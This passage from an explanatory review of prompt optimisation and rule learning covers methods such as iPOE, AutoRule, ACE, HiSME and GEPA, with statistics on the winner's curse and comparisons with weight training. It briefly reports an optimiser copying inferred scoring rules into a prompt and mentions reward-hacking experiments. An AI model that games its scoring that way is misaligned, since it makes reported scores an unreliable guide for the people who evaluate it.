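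This produces a large pool of guidelines, many of them redundant. The search starts with a bare prompt and no guidelines. In each round, it samples a few guidelines from the pool and tries five operations: adding them, removing old ones, replacing old ones with new ones, merging guidelines for the same label, and shuffling the order. The search keeps a change if it raises the F1 score on the training data. It runs for 300 or 500 rounds, depending on the model.

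The table gives F1 scores averaged over three models with 4 to 30 billion weights. The second column shows scores obtained with a few randomly chosen guidelines based on people's explanations.

| Task | No guidelines | Random guidelines | iPOE, people's explanations | iPOE, model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Health claims (HealthFC) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
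| Health claims (HealthVer) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Randomly chosen guidelines lowered the score on both sets of health claims, so a guideline can look sensible and still make results worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing guidelines well, though, because the random sets had only one guideline per label and the search could build larger sets. The two smaller models gained the most. On HealthVer, people's explanations raised the smallest model's score from 0.40 to 0.62 and the largest model's only from 0.63 to 0.64. Each search ran once, and the HealthFC test set has just 75 claims.

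Explanations written by a model worked about as well as those written by people. Using a model is cheaper, but its explanations can draw only on its training and the text. A model might infer the reason for the shop's refund label, but not if the reason is a policy that the messages never mention. HealthVer has no human explanations, so its guidelines in the third column came from HealthFC, the other health dataset. They still helped, even though HealthFC mostly covers claims about clinical research and HealthVer covers COVID-19.

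Merging was the most common edit, and it can undo some of the advantages of separate rules. In one example from Li and colleagues, a merged guideline begins with general advice on weighing medical evidence and ends with a step about rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The step comes from a claim that rivaroxaban causes more bleeding than similar drugs, so it tells the model to refute a claim if the evidence shows a lower risk of bleeding. That would be wrong for a claim that rivaroxaban causes less bleeding, and deleting the step would mean editing the general guideline.

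### Rules that reconstruct preferences

Many judgements have no correct label. If the shop wants polite replies to complaints, for instance, an employee can only compare two drafts and pick the better one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses principles written by people to revise answers and to choose between them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from the choices and searches for principles that reconstruct them.

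Suppose an employee compares pairs of draft replies and keeps choosing the one that opens with an apology. One candidate principle is "Prefer the reply that apologises first". To test it, a model guided only by that principle chooses between other pairs of drafts, and researchers compare its choices with the employee's. A good match doesn't prove that the principle was the employee's reason. If the drafts with apologies were also shorter, "Prefer the shorter reply" would match just as well.

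*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from a model's reasoning about preferences. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, received 256 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and justified each choice. It then listed the rules implied by each piece of reasoning and merged the duplicates, which typically left 1% to 2% of the original rules. One resulting rule is "Avoid assumptions when ambiguity exists; seek clarification for insufficient context."

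These rules do not go into a prompt. They serve as rewards for training another model's weights, so people can read the rules but not what the trained model has learned from them. During training, a smaller model checks each answer against each of the K rules and gives a score s of 1 or 0. The rule reward is the average, rescaled to match the size of the other reward:

rule reward = 10 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K − 7.5.

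An answer that satisfies 75% of the rules gets 0, and one that satisfies 85% gets 1. Training adds this score to the one from an ordinary reward model (a model trained to predict preferences), subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, and uses the total in GRPO.

Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B this way and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests. A judge preferred the trained model's answers 21.6% of the time, after a correction for judges' bias towards long answers. The best alternative method, GRPO with settings tuned to control length, reached 16.8%. On the preference data used for training, the lead over the best alternative was much smaller, at 77.2% against 76.1%.

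The rules alone may not explain the larger gain. The checking model also had to judge whether each answer was concise, whatever the rule was about. The AlpacaEval result fell to 14.5% and 16.5% in two variants that dropped this requirement, the rescaling or both, slightly below the best comparison method. The checks were also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong repeated each check 100 times with random sampling, the more common verdict came up about 83% of the time.

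Rules taken from the model's reasoning led to a win rate of 21.6%, compared with 19.7% for rules taken from the shorter justification it gave afterwards. Wang and Xiong suspect that the reasoning is more specific.

### From reflections to itemised playbooks

An agent can also draw rules from its own attempts. In Reflexion (2023), an agent writes a reflection on a failed attempt and uses it when trying again. ExpeL (2023) collects attempts at many tasks and extracts general lessons for new ones. Later methods build on both ideas, but the collection of lessons needs maintenance as it grows.

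One way to maintain a file of rules is to have a model rewrite the whole file after every update, but a rewrite can delete most of its contents. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran Dynamic Cheatsheet, which uses this method, on the simulated apps of AppWorld. After 60 steps, the file had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no file.

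They call this context collapse. In the shop's case, a file of 200 specific lessons might shrink to "Read each message carefully and choose the most suitable class", losing the refund rule. The collapse they reported happened in a single run, so it doesn't show how often this occurs. Compared with using no file, the long file raised the agent's score by only 3.0 points and the short one lowered it by 6.6, so the summary may have misled the agent as well as losing detail.

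Their own method, ACE, avoids rewriting the whole file. The playbook consists of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. Updates take four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. A second call to the model reads the trace and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call turns the lessons into a few new entries.
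4. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, adds the entries to the playbook and updates the counters.

An entry about refunds therefore keeps its exact wording when the agent learns something about deliveries. The original ACE design removes entries that nearly repeat others, either after each update or when the file no longer fits in the prompt, although *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* describes ACE as never deleting a lesson.

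Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones over strong alternatives. On AppWorld, the agent improved by as much as 17.1% without being given any correct answers, because it could learn from whether its code ran and what the code did. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the lessons didn't come from a stronger model. Vassilyev and colleagues report smaller gains with their version of ACE.

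ACE rests on the view that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues almost the reverse. It points out that models have more trouble finding information in the middle of a long text than near either end, and that irrelevant passages compete for their attention. On this view, raising the limit on prompt length would not solve the problem. But *GenericAgent* also warns against concise text that leaves out something essential, as happened in the collapse. Both positions allow for a large library from which the agent receives only the relevant entries, and keeping the entries separate makes that selection possible.

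### Lessons from groups of attempts

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the central comparison of GRPO without changing the model's weights. The model answers the same question several times with its current lessons in the prompt. A model then compares the attempts and writes down what made some better than others, whereas GRPO calculates a numerical advantage for each answer. This text is used to update the lessons for the next round.

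For the shop's difficult message, where only one of the four attempts was correct, the written comparison might be "The successful attempt asked what the customer wanted, while the others stopped at the first mention of a fault." An employee can read that lesson and correct it if it's wrong. The lesson can also apply to other messages immediately, whereas GRPO has to produce the same effect through many small changes to the weights.

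Comparing a successful attempt with failed ones lets the model identify a step that only the successful attempt took, which it can't do from a single failure. Vassilyev and colleagues' experiment with grouped rollouts gives this idea some support.

### HiSME: skills and rules for writing them

Some agents store their lessons as skills, which can be pieces of knowledge, workflow descriptions or functions the agent can call. *You Live More Than Once* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSME, a method that maintains a library of skills and learns how to write better ones.

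HiSME creates skills in two ways. One model call looks for reusable lessons in a single trace, and another compares groups of similar traces to find what they share. Each skill comes with a set of tests. After each task, a model judges whether the skills that the agent received were helpful, harmful or neutral. HiSME can revise a skill in response, but the new version has to pass its tests before the agent can use it. It disables a skill when

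h ≥ τ and p < τₚ,

where h is the number of harmful verdicts, p is the number of helpful ones, and τ and τₚ are fixed thresholds.

HiSME revised one skill for a share-trading program after it misled the agent. The skill had the agent reuse the number of a newly placed order when the user asked to check the order. This helped at first, but when a user asked about an old order without having placed one in that session, the skill pushed the agent towards the wrong steps. HiSME then limited the skill to cases where the user had placed the order in the previous turn. The shop made the same kind of change when it moved from "mentions getting money back" to "asks for money back now".

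Every five tasks, HiSME also reviews how its earlier skills turned out and writes up to five "meta-skills" for each model role that produces or revises skills. One is a rule against creating a workflow just because a message contains a word such as "urgent", since such skills had proved harmful or unsupported.

Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout and compared HiSME with other ways of learning from traces, including SkillX and Memento-Skills. They used two benchmarks, one that tests whether an agent calls software tools correctly over a conversation and one that sets tasks in Minecraft. They averaged the scores over three runs.

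| Success rate (%) | Tool use, 50 test tasks | Minecraft, 30 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| SkillX | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Memento-Skills | 60.7 | 83.3 |
| HiSME without meta-skills | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| HiSME | 80.0 | 85.6 |

The skill library fairly clearly helps on the tool-use tasks. It is less certain that the meta-skills help there, because the four-point difference amounts to two tasks out of 50. The version without meta-skills scored 76.0% in this comparison and 69.4% in a separate one, so its score varies by more than four points from run to run. The evidence from Minecraft is stronger, with a difference of about 14 successes in 90 attempts.

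A library can also make an agent perform worse. Another method, Agent Workflow Memory, lowered the Minecraft success rate from 68.9% to 56.7%. On the tool-use tasks, HiSME scored 54.0% when it could not compare groups of traces, below the 58.0% for an agent with no skills. Lessons from a single trace seem to need confirmation from other traces, just as a rule in Hypotheses-to-Theories needs to appear more than once.

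Training on the tool-use tasks took 11.5 million tokens, about three times as many as the final test, so the method makes sense only if the agent will reuse its skills often. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model judges the skills. If its judgments are wrong, HiSME may remove useful skills or keep harmful ones.

### Which rules have people checked?

Human checking was part of rule learning long before language models. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, could modify and test its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

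The newer methods rely mostly on scores or a model's judgements, with little human checking. Zhu and colleagues examined errors by hand in Hypotheses-to-Theories, where problems about family relationships and sums have answers anyone can verify. Wang and Xiong compared AutoRule's rules with the choices of expert annotators, which tests how well the rules predict preferences but not whether people would endorse them. For HiSME, the researchers themselves traced five meta-skills and two revised skills back to the evidence behind them. The RLIE experiments measured accuracy and included no human review of the rules.

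Li, Papay and Klinger read some of iPOE's guidelines and found them clear, but they say they ran no human study to confirm this, mainly because of the cost. One of their published prompts for detecting hate speech includes a guideline to look out for apostrophes in unusual places. The search kept that guideline in a prompt that scored well, but a human reviewer might notice it and could quickly delete it.

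## When does prompt optimisation help, and when does it do nothing?

A search can keep a guideline, such as iPOE's advice about apostrophes, because it helps or because it scored well by chance on the test examples. Most of the methods described so far keep the texts with the highest measured scores, so they can all make this mistake. In 2026, several research groups compared optimised prompts with the originals across many tasks and models. They found some large gains, but in many cases the new prompt was no better or was worse.

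### How good can a lucky prompt look?

Suppose the shop tests ten candidate prompts on 50 validation messages, and all ten have a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each measured score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt should therefore score about 60 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 71%, an apparent gain of 11 points although nothing has improved. The apparent gain is smaller when all ten prompts run on the same messages, because an easy batch raises all their scores together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is about 7.5 points.

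Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates that really do differ. On a fresh selection set, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is 1.54 for ten candidates, and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The shop's ten equal prompts have h² = 0. If real differences and noise contributed equally, h² would be 0.5 and σ about 9.8 points. The winner would then be 7.5 points better than the average candidate but would look 15 points better.

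Accepting any rewrite that scores higher than the old prompt has a similar problem. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 7 points and the test has 7 points of noise, the rewrite will still score higher than the old prompt about 16% of the time. In those cases, it will appear to improve accuracy by nearly 4 points on average.

The bias can arise without the model memorising anything. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises whenever researchers compare alternatives on the same labelled data, so it also affects people who choose between handwritten prompts.

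The gap between validation and test scores can be much larger than 11 points. In *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), the prompt selected for IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on validation and 51.5% on the test, a gap of about 45 points. Chen's figures imply 20 candidate prompts and 30 validation items. With those numbers, picking the highest scorer would inflate its validation score by about 17 points (the winner's curse), so the validation items were probably also easier than the test items.

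A small validation set can still lead to a real improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks to choose a prompt, then tested it on 500 tasks about topics not used during optimisation. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 tasks had been larger, as expected from the winner's curse.

### Comparing two prompts fairly

The remedy is to run the original prompt and the winner on the same set of examples, none of which were used in the search. If the original gets 120 of 200 messages right and the winner gets 132, the winner might have fixed 14 errors and introduced 2, or fixed 30 and introduced 18. If the two prompts were equally good, any example that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favour either. McNemar's test calculates a p-value on this basis, about 0.004 for 14 against 2 and 0.11 for 30 against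 18. The gain is six percentage points in both cases, but the evidence for it is much stronger when the prompts differ on fewer examples.

This tests one prompt, and another run of the same optimiser might write a worse one. A claim about the method itself needs several runs.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* compared techniques on the same 200 test questions from each of six datasets, with GPT-4o mini as both task model and optimiser. The original prompts averaged 74.5%, and the optimised ones 74.0% to 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimiser had. Giving the model the five most similar labelled examples for each question worked better, at up to 78.3%. The paper's McNemar tests compared only the best and second-best techniques on each dataset, and none of those differences was significant.

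### When gains and losses cancel out

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the model's result without optimisation. On one task, though, all six optimisers improved the score, by up to 6.8 points.

The title is a little misleading because the average combines one task on which optimisation worked with three on which it usually did harm. If every run on the first task was a gain, about 35 of the 54 runs on the other three (65%) were losses.

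Optimisation failed more often in another 72 runs, which used Amazon's Nova Lite. The methods included APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder. Scores were averaged for each method on each task. Of the 24 averages, 14 were below the unoptimised score, 7 were above it and 3 equalled it. The largest gain was 2.1 points and the largest loss was 4.4.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that optimisation helps only when the task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. One sentence about the format can then improve many answers. If the shop's metric accepted only a one-word label and the model usually replied in full sentences, almost any optimiser would produce a large gain.

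They also tested whether systems with two agents need joint optimisation. The shop's pipeline would need it if the best prompt for the summariser depended on the classifier's prompt. They tried ten prompts for each agent in all 100 combinations and used analysis of variance to separate the effect of each agent's prompt from that of particular combinations. The combinations never had a significant effect (p > 0.52 in every test). On systems like these, developers could optimise each prompt separately, without MIPRO's search over combinations.

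Rewriting every prompt may still not be enough. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAPO* that pipelines fail through interactions between retrieval, reasoning and formatting, so a search limited to prompts can miss the bottleneck. If the shop's software cuts off long messages before they reach the summariser, no prompt can recover a refund request from the missing text.

### Eight models on chess puzzles

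Chess is a convenient test because a program can score each answer with little compute and new puzzles are plentiful. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, ran six optimisers on eight models, with three runs for each combination. One optimiser did not work with one model, which left 141 runs. Each run used 559 puzzles for optimisation and a separate 559 for testing. The starting prompt was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", and the model also received the position and a list of legal moves.

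| Puzzles solved (%) | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 (no change) |
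| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

Four models (Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite) improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser, 25 scored higher on average than the starting prompt, 16 scored lower, and 6 scored the same. Lesort and colleagues found 14 significant gains without adjusting for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about two. The last column of the table is slightly inflated because it shows the result for the best of six methods, chosen by test score.

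The best optimiser also depended on the model. SIMBA, which adds rules and worked examples drawn from successful and failed attempts, raised Flash Lite's score by 7.6 points, while GEPA raised it by only 0.7. GEPA did better than SIMBA on Qwen and DeepSeek. A method that adds only worked examples raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%.

Some of the new prompts also helped other models. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. The prompt written for Jev raised accuracy on all seven other models. The prompt for Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the others.

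Three of the improved models then played up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program. None played significantly better moves with the optimised prompts. Getting better at puzzles, where a winning tactic always exists, didn't clearly carry over to ordinary positions.

### Limits of knowledge, length and format

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested strong reasoning models, mainly Qwen3.8-flash. Their own optimiser, which changes a prompt's fixed components one at a time, only matched the unoptimised prompt on financial analysis, contract extraction and maths. GEPA raised the financial score by 0.002, less than the 0.007 by which the same prompt's score could vary within a day. A version of their search that started from rules about the model's supposed weaknesses did much worse, and its score on the financial task collapsed in three of five runs.

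Yang and Li divide the possible causes of a low score into three kinds. Knowledge limits are facts or abilities that the model lacks. Physical limits are caps on the length of its input or output. Protocol limits are misunderstandings of instructions or formats, and they say this is the kind that prompt optimisation can fix.

One experiment tested a physical limit by cutting the allowed output to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, and no optimiser could raise it. Another tested a knowledge limit with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test on which the model got about 10% right. The original prompt and all the optimised ones got two or three of 30 test questions right. On 190 GPQA Diamond questions, GEPA learned advice about the subjects over 28 rounds, but none of its rewrites passed selection.

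The knowledge category is too broad, though, because a prompt can supply some missing facts. The model also lacks the shop's refund rule, for example, but one sentence can supply it. Hypotheses-to-Theories improved GPT-4's addition in unfamiliar bases partly by supplying missing facts. These facts help because the same few apply to many questions. Each question in Humanity's Last Exam tends to need different knowledge, so a lesson from one is of little use on the next.

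The experiments on business tasks were also very small. Yang and Li usually used 5 examples for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the test, so the optimisers had little to learn from. The noise figure of 0.007 comes from repeating the same prompt on the same questions, so it doesn't include the variation from choosing a different 20 test questions. Their results suggest that small searches do nothing, but are weaker evidence that large ones would fail.

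The financial task with GPT-6 was an exception. GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84, although another part of the paper gives the final score as 0.89. The optimiser had inferred some of the scoring rules and copied them into the prompt. When Yang and Li removed those rules, the score fell by only 0.035, so most of the gain came from clearer instructions about the calculations and accounting terms. Even with a strong model, an optimiser can clarify instructions that the original prompt left unclear.

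### Which edits go with gains?

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) studies individual edits instead of finished prompts. Its main dataset contains 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, covering five models and 11 benchmarks. Gong and Wen had GPT-4o rate each prompt for qualities such as clarity and redundancy, and used text matching to find common kinds of added phrases.

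Optimisers make different edits to different prompts, so a simple before-and-after average could be misleading. Gong and Wen estimated the probability e that a prompt would receive a given kind of edit, based on features such as its length and current accuracy. They weighted prompts that received the edit by 1/e and the others by 1/(1 − e), apart from scaling factors, and compared the two groups' average gains. Among prompts that received the edit, one with a 20% chance of receiving it counts four times as much as one with an 80% chance. The weighting makes the two groups more alike in the measured features.

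After correcting for the number of tests, they found four significant associations:

| What the edit added | Task | Difference in gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic puzzles | −8.3 |

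The effects on the last-letters task come from a single dataset. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one of two datasets, and the models already got 97% of those problems right, so edits could lower accuracy far more than they could raise it. The weighting can't correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure. For example, an optimiser may add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly, and the reminders would then appear harmful even if they did nothing.

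A small experiment by Gong and Wen shows why the details of an instruction matter. A model with 7 billion weights solved 28% of 25 arithmetic problems at first, and 60% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with a clearly marked final answer. In the data from optimisers, looser phrases about step-by-step reasoning were associated with slightly worse arithmetic, though not significantly.

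### Does reflection add anything to repeated attempts?

An optimiser that writes many prompts and keeps the best can improve the score without diagnosing anything. Chen measured how much of the improvement comes from this selection, using a search much like APE. In each round, a model saw a few random labelled examples, but no errors or traces, and wrote a new prompt. The new prompt replaced the best one so far if it scored higher on validation.

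| GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy (%) | Starting prompt | Chen's simple search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The simple search matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts. But Chen gave the search a much larger budget on HoVer after a smaller run scored only 45.7%. With the smaller run's score, the search's average would have been 59.6%. The results also come from single runs, so they don't show which method is better on any one task.

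GEPA's lead on HotpotQA fits the idea that useful feedback matters, because its feedback there lists the articles the system failed to find. When Chen gave the simple search six times as many rollouts, it reached 63.7%, still slightly below GEPA. On PUPA, a short general rule about removing private details worked better than GEPA's list of specific cases.

### What makes a gain likely?

Prompt optimisation can raise a score only if there is room for improvement. Yang and Li's model already solved all 60 of their AIME problems, so no prompt could raise its score. But a low starting score doesn't predict a gain. In Gong and Wen's data, the correlation between the room left for improvement and the gain from an edit was only 0.047. GPT-5.6 Luna failed more than two-thirds of the chess puzzles, and no optimiser helped it.

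The benefit depends more on whether a piece of text can fix many of the errors. Stating a format or labelling convention that the prompt left out is likely to do so, as Zhang and colleagues found with output formats and as the shop would find with its refund rule. Zhang and colleagues propose a test of about ten minutes to check for this before a full search.

The optimiser also needs scores that separate good prompts from bad ones. *p1* (2026) found that success depends on how much scores vary between candidate prompts, and that adding more questions can reduce this variation on mixed tasks such as maths. If one prompt is 20 points better than another on algebra but 20 points worse on geometry, the two get the same score on an equal mixture. Testing prompts on a small set of questions that clearly separates them led to better results, although a smaller set also makes scores noisier and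 may not represent the whole task.

Evidence about whether a stronger optimiser model helps is weaker. In the chess experiments, the optimiser, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55.4% of the puzzles itself, far more than any of the eight task models. Even so, four of the task models didn't improve significantly. GPT-4o mini didn't improve its own average in the *Cross-Domain Evaluation*, but a stronger optimiser might also have failed. None of these studies changed only the optimiser model.

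### Why do method papers report larger gains?

The large gains don't seem to be just errors, since Chen's run of GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini gained 10.9 points on average, close to the 12.2 that Agrawal and colleagues reported. Much of the difference between these results and the disappointing ones comes from what the researchers chose to improve.

Many method papers start from very short prompts. GEPA's one-line HotpotQA prompt, for example, left much of the task unexplained. *ESPO* (2026), a paper on a rival optimiser, also used a minimal starting prompt, because some of the methods it compares can only rewrite an existing instruction. When *ESPO* gave GEPA a strong starting prompt instead, the prompt kept growing but accuracy stagnated.

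GEPA and STEVE could also look much more or much less useful with a different selection of benchmarks. HotpotQA alone contributed 4.8 of the 10.9 points in Chen's run of GEPA. STEVE helped GPT-5.4 mini far more with counting objects than with GSM8K-Platinum, where there was almost no room to improve.

Many of the largest gains also came from small or older models, such as GPT-3.5 in STEVE's main experiments. Stronger models may already do what a generic improvement would add instructions for. But the chess results don't fit this pattern neatly, because GPT-4o Mini was the weakest model and hardly improved, while Flash Lite was among the stronger ones and improved most.

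A carefully written prompt is harder to beat than a one-line instruction. *MAGE* (2026) found that with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflective optimiser it tested. Lesort and colleagues deliberately used a minimal chess prompt and didn't test whether an optimiser could beat the best prompt a person could write for each model.

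## How do rewritten prompts compare with changing the weights?

In the best-known comparison, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and GRPO, which changes the weights, on the same six tasks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA scored higher on five of them and used far fewer rollouts. Later experiments with other models and tasks have given more mixed results, and several groups now train the weights and rewrite the prompts together.

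### GEPA against GRPO

GEPA and GRPO started from the same short prompts. GEPA rewrote the prompts and left the weights unchanged, while GRPO kept the original prompts and trained the weights for 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Qwen3 8B | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
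| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Nearly all of GEPA's six-point lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching for Wikipedia articles. On the other four, the lead averages 0.7 points. GRPO wins on AIME-2025 by about two questions out of 30.

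The claim of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full IFBench run took 3,593 rollouts. Across all six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. On four of the tasks, it needed between 6 and 179 rollouts on its feedback set to match GRPO's best validation score.

GEPA's rollout total includes validation, but GRPO's must exclude the validation it ran every 20 steps. GRPO's 500 steps, each with four questions and 12 answers per question, already account for all 24,000 rollouts.

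### Why can written feedback need fewer rollouts?

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The model gets the shop's difficult message right one time in four, so each score carries about 0.81 bits of information. For a task it solves one time in a hundred, each score carries about 0.08 bits. Feedback that names one missing article out of 1,000 equally likely ones carries about 10 bits. The model can also use what it already knows to interpret the feedback, whereas it can interpret little from a bare score.

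GRPO also needs many small updates, and it learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested this case with a puzzle that asks for a path between two points in a network. The untrained model almost never solved it, and reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When GEPA also rewrote the prompts, using feedback on where each path had failed, scores began to rise around step 50.

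Feedback doesn't explain all of GEPA's lead over GRPO. MIPROv2, which uses scores and worked examples but no written feedback, reached 55.3% on HotpotQA and 47.3% on HoVer, well ahead of GRPO on both. One likely reason is that GRPO had to keep the one-line starting prompts, which left out much of the task. Over all six tasks, though, MIPROv2 gained only 2.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, partly because its AIME score fell from 27.3% to 20.0%. MIPROv2 did use fewer rollouts than GRPO.

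### How strong was the GRPO baseline?

Agrawal and colleagues trained the weights with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small added set. For a table of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + cBA,

where c is a constant and B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting in these experiments, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

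To check whether LoRA was limiting GRPO, the researchers also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer with a single search prompt. GEPA's lead was about the same, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the HoVer result. The researchers didn't run this check on the other five tasks.

The training budget is a more serious concern. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts with GRPO, so a limit of 24,000 may have stopped it early. They chose settings such as the learning rate by trying several values by hand. They also report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the run, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times, which might help explain why it gained just one point on HotpotQA. The experiment shows that GEPA does better on a small budget, but not which method would do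 better on a large one.

It also covers only one small model, because GRPO needs access to the weights and so could not run on GPT-4.1 Mini. Other groups have repeated some of the GEPA tests. *ROMA* (2026), for instance, reports GEPA scores on three of the benchmarks, but compares them with an extended version of GEPA, not with GRPO. The closest thing to an independent comparison of prompt optimisation with weight training comes from work on training both.

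### Where training the weights wins

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Evolutionary System Prompt Learning (E-SPL), compared reinforcement learning with a prompt search similar to GEPA. They used DeepSeek-v3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, for three mathematics tests and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for answering questions with a search tool. The table's last column shows the two approaches combined.

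| Success rate (%) | Untrained | Prompts only | Weights only | Both (E-SPL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search | | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Rewriting prompts and training the weights did about equally well on mathematics, but training the weights scored ten points higher on search. There were only 64 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and most results in the table come from single runs.

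The search result is still surprising because some of the questions came from HotpotQA, where GEPA had beaten GRPO by 19 points. But the experiments differed. GEPA improved one-line prompts inside a fixed sequence of searches and received lists of missing articles as feedback. Zhang and colleagues' model chose when and what to search, which perhaps gave training more to improve. Its starting prompt already had numbered instructions and an example, so a better prompt could add less.

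*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends testing three explanations separately when such results disagree: differences in how efficiently the methods use rollouts, in the quality of their feedback, and in which behaviours they can produce. None of the comparisons so far separates all three.

Tiwari and colleagues write that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Agrawal, a joint first author of that study, also worked on GEPA, so this criticism doesn't come from a rival group. Optimised prompts also fell short of reinforcement learning in two of three reward-hacking experiments.

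### What text can't easily carry

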